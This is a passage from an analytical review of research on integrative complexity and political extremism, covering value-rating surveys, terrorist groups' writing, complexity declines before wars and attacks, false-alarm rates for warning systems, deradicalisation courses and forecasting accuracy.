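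Extremists might have given more varied ratings because they answered carelessly. To check, Rigoli used 1,023 of the Italians, who had retaken the questionnaire two months later. Careless people should contradict their earlier answers more often, but extremists were as consistent as moderates (the correlation between extremism and consistency was .008).

This check doesn't correct for some people's habit of using the ends of a rating scale. Such a person would call equality "of supreme importance", say that wealth is opposed to her principles, and call herself "strongly left". Someone with the same opinions who avoids strong answers would give milder ratings and call herself "moderately left". The first woman would appear to have both more sharply divided values and more extreme politics. She would also give much the same answers two months later, because her habit would not have changed.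 Rigoli subtracted each person's average rating from their answers, which corrects for rating everything highly but not for spreading ratings widely.

His equation can't separate the two explanations. A habit of using the ends of the scale multiplies all of a person's ratings by roughly the same amount, as β does. He also found that people whose ratings varied widely within one family of values tended to have widely varying ratings in the others, which fits either explanation. The correlations are so small that even a modest habit could produce all of them.

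Researchers could measure extremism without a rating scale, for example by party membership or by votes on particular policies. They could also have people rate things like soups or wallpaper and control for the spread of those ratings. But Rigoli suspects that some people draw sharp distinctions among all sorts of things, in which case the control would remove part of what he wants to measure. It would be better to have people make choices, such as how much income they would give up for equality. If someone who rates equality at the top of the scale would give up no more than someone who rates it lower, their ratings differ because they answer questionnaires differently.

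Even if extremists have a higher β, that would not make them monists. Suppose a woman's inclinations are 2 for equality, 1.8 for freedom and −1 for wealth. Multiplied by a β of 0.5, they give ratings of 1, 0.9 and −0.5. With a β of 2, the ratings are 4, 3.6 and −2. The spread is four times as wide, but equality and freedom are still close together at the top, and both now matter more to her. According to the value pluralism model, she should find a conflict between them harder than before and write about it in a more complex way. A monist who cares only about equality might give ratings of 4, 0 and 0, which are less spread out than hers.

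β also has no effect on the order of a person's values. In his 1986 test, Tetlock had people rank their values, and this woman would have given him the same ranking with either β. So Rigoli's results are compatible with the value pluralism model but don't confirm its central claim, which is about how close together a person's most important competing values are. He didn't measure how people reasoned, either.

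### Mixed feelings

People who hold conflicting values should have mixed feelings about politicians, since any party that serves one value will probably neglect another. Burger examined this using surveys from three German elections, with 4,789 people in 2013, 13,808 in 2017 and 6,528 in 2021. Respondents rated how positive and how negative they felt about leading candidates or parties on separate scales from 1 to 5. He calculated ambivalence as the average of the two ratings minus the gap between them. Someone who gives both ratings a 4 scores 4, while a devoted supporter who answers 5 for positive and 1 for negative scores −1.

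When he combined the candidates or parties within each survey, ambivalence was lower towards both ends of the political spectrum than in between. In 2017, ambivalence about both Angela Merkel and Martin Schulz clearly peaked left of centre, much as Tetlock would expect, but in 2021 the position of the peak varied by candidate. Ambivalence about Olaf Scholz in 2021 didn't follow the overall pattern at all, and the evidence on the Free Democrats in 2013 was mixed.

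The curves were also fairly flat. Political ideology accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ambivalence towards Merkel and Schulz. For 2013, Burger compares people at the far left of the scale with people just right of its midpoint. The difference in their average ambivalence towards the Christian Democrats corresponds to a rise from 23% to 28% in the chance that a voter changes parties during the campaign.

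The formula may make some moderates look torn when they are only indifferent. A person with no feelings about Merkel in either direction rates both positive and negative feelings at 1 and gets an ambivalence score of 1, which is higher than the devoted supporter's −1. Burger controlled for interest in politics and for how much people liked each candidate overall, which should reduce this effect. People who were more interested in politics were less ambivalent, which is a problem for context theory if it predicts that political engagement gives people more mixed views. But people can know a party's case thoroughly and still detest the party.

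Burger attributes the pattern to a less flexible style of thinking among extremists, but he says that neither his research nor anyone else's had shown that thinking style causes it.

### Ignoring bad information and good

People sometimes take simple reasoning to mean not thinking much. Brandt, Evans and Crawford (2015), in *The unthinking or confident extremist?*, tested that idea with 6,767 people, using questions unrelated to politics. The questions involved anchoring, the tendency to make an estimate close to a number one has just seen. In one task, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Political Extremists Are Less Susceptible to Common Cognitive Bias*, some participants were told that the distance from New York to San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles and others that it is less than 6,000, and then all of them guessed the distance. People who rely on the number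 they were given should guess lower in the first group than in the second.

"The Unthinking or Confident Extremist?" (Brandt, Evans and Crawford, 2015) reports three studies of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just been shown. Extremists' estimates were less influenced by the experimenters' numbers than moderates' were. Extremists were also more convinced that their own political beliefs were superior, and this conviction, unlike education, statistically accounted for at least part of the difference. When people came up with their own starting number, extremists and moderates adjusted it about as much as each other, so extremists apparently discounted the experimenters' numbers because they came from somebody else. The results count against the idea that extremists are mentally lazy, but they don't show that extremists reason in complex ways,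 since a person can ignore a suggested number without weighing anything.

Ignoring other people's information is useful when the information is worthless, but it should be a handicap when the information is good. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right…* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) examined the second case. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, so that none of them can choose a method that favours their own side. Tetlock, Conway and van Prooijen took part in this one. The team listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and dropped every one that any of the rivals thought was flawed, which left only how far people change their minds when they see evidence.

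The researchers asked 6,181 Americans to rate the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, such as that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. Half of the claims favoured the left and half favoured the right. Participants then read that research at a named university supported each claim, and rated it again. Most people's ratings moved towards the evidence, by about 13 to 20 points on average. Ratings moved about 1 to 1.5 points less for each standard deviation by which a person was more extreme.

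Conservatives also moved slightly less than liberals, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in each of the two studies. On general and social ideology, the far right moved least, but on economic issues the effect was stronger on the far left. The former opponents agreed that moderates were the least rigid and that the differences were very small. They also agreed that studying when ideology goes with rigidity would be more useful than continuing to ask which side is more rigid. They could not agree on whether the results favoured the view that the right is more rigid or the view that left and right are equally rigid.

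Moving less isn't always a fault. Participants in the first study saw only one sentence of evidence, which someone who had read a lot about the economy could reasonably ignore. A person who already rates a claim at 95 can go up by at most five points. Changing one's mind is also different from reasoning in a complex way. The resident whose letter about Mill Street scored 7 might be the least likely person in town to change her opinion, because she has already considered most of what anyone could tell her.

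Psychologists have also given people tests of cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to a new rule or strategy when the old one stops working. These tests usually have no political content, so they are less likely than questionnaires to favour one side's opinions. Zmigrod, Rentfrow and Robbins (2019), in *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes*, tested 1,047 people in Britain and the United States. Less flexible people were more willing to endorse violence to protect their nation, and people who endorsed it were more willing to die for their nation. The models accounted for about 31% of the variation in willingness to die, but endorsement of violence was also a predictor, so inflexibility alone could account for much less. The study measured extremism by attitudes to violence that many people on the far left and far right don't share.

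Deverson and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of flexibility and extreme beliefs and found more support for the view that extremists are inflexible than for context theory. They warn that many of the studies were weak or only indirectly relevant, and that researchers use "flexibility" for several different abilities. The evidence against context theory is therefore not decisive, particularly since hardly any of this research covers how well people argue about politics, where extremists should do best according to the theory.

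### How large the differences are

Most of these measures give results in the same direction. The table below compares the studies that allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation between people is associated with political extremism.

| Study | Extremists, compared with moderates | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tetlock | Spoke less complexly in interviews | About 40% |
| Rigoli | Rated their values further apart | 1% to 3% |
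| Burger | Had fewer mixed feelings about two candidates | About 2% |
| Bowes and colleagues | Changed their minds less after seeing evidence | About 0.5% |

(The figure for Tetlock comes from combining the two extreme groups and comparing them with the two moderate ones. The figure for Burger covers all the effects of ideology, including any difference between left and right.)

The British study stands out, and it is the only one in the table that measured integrative complexity. Extremism may have more to do with complexity than with ratings or changes of mind. But Van Hiel and Mervielde's correlations were in the opposite direction, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. Professional politicians have unusually well-organised ideologies, and parties may promote extremists who speak bluntly. Tetlock also averaged ten passages for each person, which removes much of the noise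 that weakens correlations in surveys. With only 12 people in each extreme group, a few unusual members could have exaggerated the gap.

The difference in size matters for judging individuals. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen moderate socialist in Tetlock's study would have a higher complexity score than a randomly chosen extreme socialist about 93% of the time. In the data from Bowes and colleagues, the more extreme of two randomly chosen people would have moved less towards the evidence than the other about 52% of the time.

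## The writings of violent groups and what they predict

The extreme socialists and conservatives in Tetlock's study of the House of Commons wanted to change the economy by passing laws, but governments worry more about extremists who use violence. American and Canadian defence and security agencies have paid psychologists to find out whether violent extremists write differently, and whether a change in their writing is a warning sign of an attack.

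Researchers have made three claims about complexity and violence: violent groups write more simply than peaceful groups with similar aims, complexity falls shortly before violence, and teaching people to weigh more values makes them less extreme. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a violent group's statements always got the lowest complexity score, the group would write more simply than its peaceful counterpart, but its scores couldn't be used to predict when it would attack. And if complexity fell before attacks only because the attackers had already made up their minds, teaching people to weigh more values might not prevent any attacks.

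### Violent groups and their peaceful counterparts

A fair comparison needs groups that have similar aims but disagree about whether to kill for them. *The language of violence* (Smith, Suedfeld and colleagues, 2008) paired each of two terrorist groups, the central al-Qaeda organisation and al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, with a group that worked in the same setting and had a similar ideology but did not use terrorist violence. Both terrorist groups scored lower for integrative complexity than their counterparts. In their writing, they also referred more to power, achievement and loyalty to their own side, and made more hostile religious remarks about their enemies, such as calling them infidels.

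In 2011 Conway and four co-authors scored statements from two terrorist groups and two ideologically similar peaceful groups for dialectical and elaborative complexity separately. The terrorist groups scored lower on both, especially on elaborative complexity. The elaborative result is surprising because strong attitudes usually go with low dialectical but high elaborative complexity. Unusually strong convictions alone would therefore not explain why the terrorist groups developed the case for their own side less fully than the peaceful groups did. One possible reason is that a peaceful opposition group relies mainly on arguments to win people over, whereas a terrorist group also issues statements to threaten people or praise its dead. The difference may therefore have as much to do with the purpose of the statements as with how the groups think.

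Miller (2018), a scholar of religion who has translated many of Osama bin Laden's speeches, objects in *Terrorist violence and the enrollment of psychology in predicting Muslim extremism* to how the groups were sorted. Miller reports that the US Department of Homeland Security gave contributors to the 2011 project access to texts on condition that they treat al-Qaeda as terrorist and a Saudi opposition group, the Movement for Islamic Reform in Arabia, as non-terrorist, although the law at the time classed both as terrorist organisations. The department's analyst justified this by saying that the Saudi group had not yet engaged in terrorist violence. That seems a sensible way to sort groups in a study of violence, but the comparison would be more reassuring if the researchers had chosen it themselves.

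A bigger problem is that there are only four groups. Coders can make each group's average precise by scoring hundreds of its paragraphs, but that doesn't increase the number of groups. One group in each pair will score lower, so even if violence had nothing to do with complexity, the violent group would score lower in both pairs a quarter of the time. In the 2008 study, the two violent groups were also branches of the same organisation.

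The University of Maryland's *Predicting Terrorist Attacks by Automating Integrative Complexity* (2017), a white paper proposing a program to forecast attacks, lists several other comparisons with similar results. In one, bin Laden's statements were simpler than those of George W. Bush, Tony Blair, and officials of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In another, two jihadist magazines were simpler than other kinds of magazine, though one of them, *Inspire*, became more complex over time.

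Violent groups also differ from one another in complexity. Houck, Repke and Conway (2017) scored the integrative complexity of public statements that leading members of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) made between 2004 and 2014. ISIL's statements were less complex overall and became simpler over time, while al-Qaeda's hardly changed. Over the same decade ISIL overtook al-Qaeda in recruits, money, territory and weapons.

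Simple messages may well recruit better, and successful revolutionaries have tended to write simply until they took power. But ISIL was also at war for much of the decade, and prolonged strain makes writing simpler. With only two organisations and one trend in each, almost anything that changed in ISIL and not in al-Qaeda could explain the difference between them. It would help to know whether recruitment rose before or after ISIL's statements became simpler.

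### Lone attackers

People who attack alone don't have to write for an organisation, so their texts might tell us more about how they think. Baele, in *Lone-Actor Terrorists’ Emotions and Cognition* (2017), started from three lists of lone attackers and discarded everyone who had not left a political text in English as a native speaker. Eleven people remained. They included Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Baele compared them with Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela, as radicals who rejected violence. (Mandela is an odd choice, since he helped to found the armed wing of the African National Congress.)

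Baele used LIWC, the commercial dictionary, to find what percentage of each person's words belonged to various categories. The averages were as follows.

| Words expressing | Lone attackers | Gandhi, King and Mandela |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 1.74% | 0.82% |
| Resentment | 3.31% | 3.30% |
| Cause and effect | 2.46% | 1.80% |
| Hesitation | 2.16% | 1.91% |
| Certainty | 1.84% | 2.17% |

The attackers expressed more anger than the three activists and wrote more about cause and effect, and these were the only statistically significant differences. They were no more resentful. Baele concludes that the results clearly refute the idea that lone attackers lack cognitive sophistication. He suggests that they are angry because they have built elaborate theories that blame somebody for everything.

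The apparent contradiction with the findings about groups may not be real, because Baele counted words and did not score integrative complexity. The Mill Street resident who traced the town's prosperity from the ox-cart to the motor van described many causes and effects but still scored 1, because he allowed only one view of one consideration. A conspiracy theorist can do the same over 300 pages. A human coder might score these manifestos high on elaborative complexity and low on dialectical complexity, or low on both, and we can't tell which from the table.

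The choice of authors matters too, because attackers who write manifestos probably like explaining things more than those who leave no writing. Baele limits his conclusions to attackers who write and circulate a political message. Some of the texts are also very short. In the shortest, which has 428 words, the difference of 0.66 percentage points in causal words would be about three words. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that someone who writes intricately is harmless.

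### Before a war

Research on warning signs began with governments. In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 led to the First World War and the Korean War. The 1911 dispute over Morocco, the 1948 Berlin blockade and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were settled without war. They found that leaders' messages were significantly simpler in the crises that ended in war. Complexity fell between the early phase and the climax of both those crises, but held steady or rose in the peaceful ones.

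Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, examined UN General Assembly speeches about the Middle East from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Speeches by every party except the Soviet Union became less complex in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. Israel's and America's speeches were the most complex in peacetime, and Israel's showed the largest drop in complexity before the wars.

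Israeli and Arab speeches were also simple in 1976, the last year in the study. Suedfeld and colleagues thought this might reflect the escalating civil war in Lebanon or mean that a major war was coming. The Arab speeches came from Egypt and Syria, but in November 1977 Egypt's president flew to Jerusalem to offer peace, and Egypt and Israel signed a treaty in 1979. Israel did invade southern Lebanon in 1978, so someone who wanted to could count the warning as correct. A warning can be tested properly only if the forecaster says in advance who will fight whom, and by when.

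Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, studied nine twentieth-century crises that ended in a surprise attack. The attackers' complexity fell from three months before the attack to two to four weeks before it. The victims' complexity rose from then until one week before the attack, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack.

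There are two plausible explanations for the attackers' decline. In line with Suedfeld's cognitive manager model, the leaders may have become exhausted and looked for a simple way out, such as attacking. Or they may have already decided to attack and stopped weighing alternatives. The victims' scores slightly favour the second explanation, because both governments were in the same confrontation and presumably under strain, but only the attacker knew what it was going to do. More time and rest could help exhausted leaders find a peaceful solution, but would probably do little to change the minds of leaders who had settled on war.

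Because all nine of these crises ended in an attack, the study can show what attackers' statements tend to look like, but not how often complexity falls without an attack following. Comparisons of war with peace are more useful for that. *War Motives*, a University of Michigan presentation, covers nine paired crises and reports higher complexity in the ones that ended peacefully. By 2010 Suedfeld considered the link between falling complexity and war one of the best-established results in the field.

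An analyst would still have to decide whose words to score. According to research cited in the University of Maryland paper, the complexity of the Russian defence minister's statements fell when Russia was deciding to seize Crimea, but the complexity of Vladimir Putin's did not. The analyst would also usually have only public statements. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that President Kennedy's team was significantly more complex in private than in public. They found no significant difference between the "hawks", who favoured force, and the "doves", who didn't, so an analyst couldn't have used complexity to tell them apart even with a perfect transcript of the meetings.

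*The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (Morrison, 2024) is the largest recent test, covering American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government from the nineteenth century to the twenty-first. It tests two competing hypotheses: complex leaders might avoid violence because they are better at finding solutions that both sides can accept, or simple leaders might avoid it because they sound resolute and others are afraid to attack them. Lower complexity was associated with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which supports the first hypothesis. But the result for starting violence, which matters most for early warning, was not statistically significant.

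Morrison scored the texts with AutoIC, whose errors would tend to hide a weak relationship, so complexity may still have some connection with starting violence. But circumstances could explain part of what he did find. In an earlier presentation, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, Morrison (2023) reported that the link between low complexity and extreme responses disappeared once he controlled for threat and for whether the crisis had a violent trigger. For example, the sinking of a leader's ships is likely to make the leader both write simply and hit back.

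### Before a terrorist attack

The evidence on terrorist groups is weaker and shows a different pattern. Conway and his co-authors found that both dialectical and elaborative complexity rose until about two months before an attack. In the final month, dialectical complexity fell while elaborative complexity kept rising. They associate this combination with defending a position, and it also appears when people lie.

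If the pattern is real, the overall score could be a poor guide because its two parts move in opposite directions. A program designed to detect the decline seen before wars might find none. Terrorist groups had less elaborative complexity than peaceful ones on average, but more than their own usual level when they were about to attack. An analyst would therefore have to compare each group's statements with its own earlier ones, since a comparison with peaceful groups would make an attack seem least likely in the month when it was most likely.

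Even a change in one person's statements can be misleading. Psychologists have used LIWC to count how often bin Laden said words such as "but", "except" and "without", which they treated as a sign of complex thinking. In texts collected by the FBI, these words became more common from the late 1980s onwards. Miller ran the same count on a CIA collection and on his own translations, where the words averaged 1.9% and 1.87% of the total, against 2.72% in the FBI's texts. In the CIA's collection, the figure dropped to between 0.41% and 1.32% in the year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and jumped to 4.55% just after them.

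The apparent warning in Miller's example comes from comparing different kinds of texts and dating one of them by its release. The texts from before the attacks were bin Laden's brief remarks at a press conference, where he deferred to better-qualified speakers, and his welcome to guests at his son's wedding. The text from after the attacks was a re-release of an interview he had given to an American journalist in 1998, three years earlier, so the attacks couldn't have changed his words. Miller's example concerns word counts, and a human coder would have noticed that one of the texts came from a wedding. But a program that collected statements by release date would make the same mistake whatever method it used to score them.

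### Why a real difference makes a poor alarm

Suppose that all these problems were solved and violent people really did write more simply. An agency monitors 10,000 authors, of whom 10 will turn violent. Its test catches 80% of the violent ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (These figures are illustrative. No study has found that a complexity test is this accurate.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
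| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will turn violent | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Will not | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,007 | 8,993 | 10,000 |

The agency gets 8 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A flagged author has about a 1 in 126 chance of turning violent, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an author picked at random. The test is informative, but investigators would have to look into more than a hundred harmless people for each dangerous one they found, and would still miss two people who turn violent.

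The assumed accuracy is also generous. If scores follow bell curves, a test can catch 80% while wrongly flagging 10% only if the two groups' averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. The gap between moderate and extreme socialists in Tetlock's study was about that large, which is unusual. With a gap of half a standard deviation, the test would produce about two correct alarms alongside the same 999 false ones. For the test to catch 80% and have half of its alarms be correct, the gap would have to be about four standard deviations.

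Repeated monitoring produces more false alarms. If the agency tested everyone monthly and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 72% of the harmless authors at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, because some harmless people always write simply. Comparing each author's writing with his own earlier writing would reduce those errors, but then the agency would flag people who were tired or under stress.

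The same test would be much more useful where violence is common. If 30 of 100 serious international crises end in war (again, an illustrative figure), the test would flag 24 of those 30 and wrongly flag 7 of the other 70, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be correct. An analyst who already has good reason to fear a war might therefore learn something from a fall in complexity. The University of Maryland's white paper proposes starting with one known terrorist group, which at least avoids searching for a handful of attackers among thousands of strangers. But it doesn't estimate how many false alarms its program would raise, which would be a better guide than any average to whether the program was worth building.

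### Teaching people to weigh more values

Some psychologists have tried to reduce extremism instead of predicting it. Sara Savage and José Liht developed courses to lower barriers between Muslims and other people in Britain. Eolene Boyd-MacMillan and colleagues worked on I SEE! Scotland, a programme against sectarianism that the Global Center on Cooperative Security (2019) cites in a policy brief on this approach. The courses are meant to change how people think about a conflict without telling them which side is right.

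Savage, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Social Polarization Through Critical Thinking*, explain how one of them works. The British Red Cross and psychologists at the University of Cambridge designed "Living Well With Difference" for English secondary schools. A session goes roughly like this:

1. Pupils hear a story about prejudice or tension between groups, which is meant to stir their feelings.
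2. They face a challenge or mild threat that brings out blame and judgement. The course teaches them to notice what they are sensing and feeling, so that they can step back from it.
3. In role play, randomly assigned groups with different priorities argue with one another. One side might want safety and security, for example, and the other innovation and change. Pupils look for exceptions, causes and other points of view (differentiation), then for links and common ground between them (integration).
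4. The opposing groups work out a practical solution that respects the values most important to each side.

The course opens with emotion because Savage and colleagues think that people under threat fall back on "us versus them" thinking, and that a purely logical exercise wouldn't prepare anyone for that. Following Tetlock, the course also sets up a conflict between values, and it helps pupils stay calm enough to think about it. It aims to help pupils see some validity in another view without giving up their own important commitments.

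The pupils first name the group they identify with and the group most different from it. They write paragraphs about these groups at the start and end of the course, and two independent coders score the paragraphs for complexity to measure the course's effect. Savage and colleagues report that complexity rose as expected, and give the detailed results in a separate 2020 paper.

A rise between the first test and the second isn't enough to show that the course worked. Pupils may write more the second time because they know the teacher and the task. They are also a little older, and something in the news may have changed how they think about the other group. Researchers can control for these changes by giving the same two tests to similar pupils who haven't taken the course, preferably with classes assigned at random. A third test some months later would show whether the gain lasted.

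In *Increasing integrative complexity on convicted terrorists in Indonesia*, Putra, Erikha and colleagues tried something similar with 38 convicted terrorists, holding four meetings to talk about humanity, peace and harmony between groups. They scored 59 statements for integrative complexity, which was higher in the second, third and fourth meetings than in the first.

It is encouraging that convicted terrorists can reason in more complex ways about such things, but the gain is hard to interpret. Complexity was already higher by the second meeting, possibly because people were guarded with strangers at first and relaxed once they knew them. Any change of topic between meetings could also have affected the scores. The statistics also look odd, because the published test result fits 59 separate cases scored at all four meetings, but only 38 people took part. If Putra and colleagues counted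 some people more than once as separate cases, the result is less certain than it appears.

### Changed minds or better paragraphs

Suppose that a school near Mill Street runs a course of this kind. At the start, a girl who wants the street closed writes:

> Shopkeepers only care about money. They don't care if we get run over.

At the end, she writes:

> Shopkeepers worry about losing customers, and I can see why, because some of them have families to support. But we need to be able to walk to school safely.

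Her score has gone from 1 to 3. She may now understand the shopkeepers better, or she may be writing to please the adults who run the course. They collect the paragraphs, and for several weeks they praised everyone who mentioned the other side. Coders who don't know which paragraph came first can't correct for this, because the second paragraph really is more complex.

Researchers could find out more by having someone unconnected with the course ask pupils about a topic it never covered. A pupil who has become better at weighing values should also write in a more complex way about, say, whether her grandmother should move into a home. Researchers could also use a better comparison group. Half the classes could take the course while the other half learned to write balanced essays, with phrases such as "on the other hand" but no role play or discussion of their own feelings. If both halves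 improved equally on the paragraphs, the scores would be no evidence that the rest of the course had added anything.

None of this would show that the course makes anyone less likely to hurt people. The school programme measures its impact by complexity scores, and the Indonesian researchers report them too, but these scores don't measure how participants behaved afterwards. If 1 pupil in 1,000 would otherwise turn violent and the course halved that rate, a direct test of its effect on violence would need about 47,000 pupils on the course and another 47,000 off it to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

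Researchers could measure behaviour that is more common than violence, such as bullying, sharing hateful material, or choosing to work with someone from the other group when nobody is marking it. A study of a few hundred pupils might detect a change in those. With convicted terrorists, researchers could follow what happens after release, including whether people go back to their old organisation. Reoffending is probably much more common among them than violence is among schoolchildren, so a trial could be far smaller. It would still need more than 38 people and a comparison group that hadn't attended the meetings.

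## Whether complex reasoning is better and pluralism safer

People who teach courses like these assume that weighing more values is good. The American debate over slavery is a hard case for that assumption, because nearly everyone now thinks the abolitionists were right, and they weighed competing values very little.

In *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America* (1994), Philip Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson compared four groups of prominent Americans by scoring what each group said and wrote about slavery before the Civil War.

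| Group | What they wanted | Average complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abolitionists | End slavery everywhere | 1.6 |
| Free-soil Republicans | Tolerate it in the South but keep it out of new territories | 2.5 |
| Buchanan Democrats | Tolerate it in the South and let settlers decide elsewhere | 2.2 |
| Defenders of slavery | Preserve it and let it spread | 1.6 |

Abolitionists and defenders of slavery had the same average integrative complexity, so the measure doesn't track moral truth. The higher-scoring groups in the middle were willing to leave millions of people enslaved for the sake of peace. The value pluralism model predicts this pattern. As Suedfeld and colleagues point out, moderates who opposed slavery had conflicting values, since they also wanted to preserve the Union. Holding office doesn't explain the pattern, because Democrats held the presidency from 1853 to 1861 and still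 scored lower than the Republicans who opposed them.

The scoring rules put abolitionists at a disadvantage, because they could hardly treat a claim to own people as a legitimate perspective. But one of them could have written this:

> If we end slavery now, we may start a war that kills people who never owned a slave. If we wait, we keep the peace for a while, but the slaveholders grow richer and better armed. Each year of delay makes the war bloodier when it comes, so we can't save lives by waiting.

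This would score 5 because it states how peace now affects lives later. It is still as firmly abolitionist as any text that scores 1.

The study shows that simple reasoning can accompany a right answer or a terrible one. But it covers only one dispute, so it doesn't show that complexity is unrelated to being right in general. We also remember the abolitionists partly because they were right, and have forgotten most of the single-minded campaigners who were wrong. To find out whether complex reasoners are right more often, researchers would need a long list of moral disputes, chosen before anyone scored the texts, and some agreement about who was right in each.

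### One style, two verdicts

Tetlock and Tyler's *Churchill's Cognitive and Rhetorical Style* (1996) compares two disputes from the 1930s, when Winston Churchill demanded a hard line against Nazi Germany and fought plans to give India more self-government. He argued more simply than his opponents on both subjects. Most people now admire him for the first campaign but not the second. Suedfeld and colleagues list the paper among the studies that found no strategic difference between public and private statements, so Churchill probably thought much as he spoke.

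*Winston 'Hanging Hairy from a Branch'*, a Dalhousie University thesis, argues that Churchill's aims in India resembled an older, Victorian idea of empire as something to exploit. It disputes the view that he saw clearly about Germany but was irrational about India. If the thesis is right, his simple speeches about India expressed a bad goal rather than a failure to think, and more complex reasoning might only have helped him pursue it.

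Suedfeld and colleagues conclude that complexity is "normatively neutral", meaning unrelated to whether a decision is moral or correct. Alongside the abolitionists and Churchill, they cite Ronald Reagan's description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire, which they think was morally and practically justified. That example is more contentious, and they say only that American policy "arguably" helped cause the Soviet collapse. Readers with other politics would choose other examples, which is a weakness of arguing from famous cases.

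### Two portraits of a complex thinker

Many psychologists have thought that more complex reasoning is simply better. Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, for example, reserves its highest stages for people who recognise trade-offs among competing principles. People who score high on integrative complexity tend to reach higher stages on Kohlberg's measure, but both measures give higher scores for some of the same features, so the correlation is not independent evidence that complex thinkers are morally better.

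*Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) sets out four descriptions of these managers that could each be true.

| | Flattering | Unflattering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Complex** | Open-minded, creative, independent, a good listener | Indecisive, impractical, easily misled, quarrelsome |
| **Simple** | Decisive, calm, principled, loyal to the team | Overconfident, rigid, contemptuous of other views |

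To see which were accurate, they studied 131 business students, who filled in questionnaires and made up stories about pictures. Coders scored the stories for complexity. Ninety-four of the students also spent a weekend with trained assessors, who interviewed them about their lives and watched them in group discussions, games and a management exercise. The assessors didn't know the complexity scores or that anyone would use their ratings for this purpose.

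The more complex students described themselves as more open and creative, but less conscientious and less inclined to go along with other people. Assessors who rated personality found them narcissistic and somewhat antagonistic. Assessors who rated managerial ability thought these students showed more initiative and were more objective about themselves. So both views of the complex thinker were partly right, and the assessors' impressions depended on what they were rating.

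Complex students' stories also contained more signs of a desire for power. This result is less secure because the researchers took both measures from the same stories, and a story about office politics might score high on both. Suedfeld and colleagues suggest that complex students may have received unflattering ratings because they resented the gruelling weekend of assessment more than the others did. Asking the students' colleagues to rate them during an ordinary month could test this explanation.

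### What complexity costs

Some evidence links complex thinking to better results. Experiments that lead people to think in more complex ways usually reduce their overconfidence. People who think in complex ways are also more likely to negotiate agreements that benefit both sides, as in Koo and Min's study. In a military example from Suedfeld and colleagues, Robert E. Lee held off three Union commanders who had more troops but much lower complexity scores. He did less well against George Meade, whose score nearly matched his, and Ulysses Grant, whose score exceeded it. But Lee's army was also shrinking by then, so he might have struggled against Grant regardless of either man's complexity.

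Complex thinkers can also lose confidence when they should keep it. Suppose you learn that a student hasn't opened the textbook for an exam, and you conclude that he will probably fail. If you then hear that he plays tennis and has two sisters, you should be as sure as before, but people tend to become less sure. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that complex thinkers were especially prone to this, apparently because they look for relevance in everything.

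Lower confidence can therefore make forecasts better or worse. Forecasting researchers use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability a person gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Complex thinking might lead someone to say 80% where she would have said 95%. Her average score then improves from about 0.18 to 0.16 if such events happen 80% of the time, but worsens from about 0.05 to 0.07 if they happen 95% of the time.

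Thinking also takes time, and some decisions can't wait. Tetlock and colleagues describe complex thinkers as prone to putting off hard decisions or passing them to others, as the mock drug regulators did. Simple thinkers notice sooner when further thought no longer helps. They may also be harder to exploit. Neville Chamberlain, whose reasoning at the 1938 Munich conference was comparatively complex, tried to deter Hitler while reassuring him that Britain understood Germany's legitimate security concerns. Hitler, whose reasoning scored low on complexity, outmanoeuvred him.

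Complexity may not have been to blame for that. Chamberlain was wrong about what Hitler wanted, and a simple thinker can make the same mistake. Someone could also write a paragraph at level 7 about when concessions satisfy an opponent and when they encourage him, and conclude that Britain should rearm and concede nothing. The greater danger is a habit of assuming that the other side must have a point. An opponent who knows this can invent grievances and win a concession for each one.

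### Forecasters' reasons

Forecasting tournaments allow a cleaner test than history because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Open-minded people were more accurate, as were those with greater cognitive ability or political knowledge. But open-mindedness is a trait, and the study's summary doesn't cover whether accurate forecasters wrote in more complex ways.

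Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used AutoIC to score the reasons people gave for their forecasts in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Among 485 forecasters in 2019, accuracy correlated with dialectical complexity at .20, overall complexity at .17 and elaborative complexity at .11. In an earlier set of tournaments, with 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, accuracy correlated with both dialectical and overall complexity at .28. Dialectical and overall complexity therefore each accounted for roughly 3% to 8% of the variation in accuracy, and elaborative complexity for about 1%.

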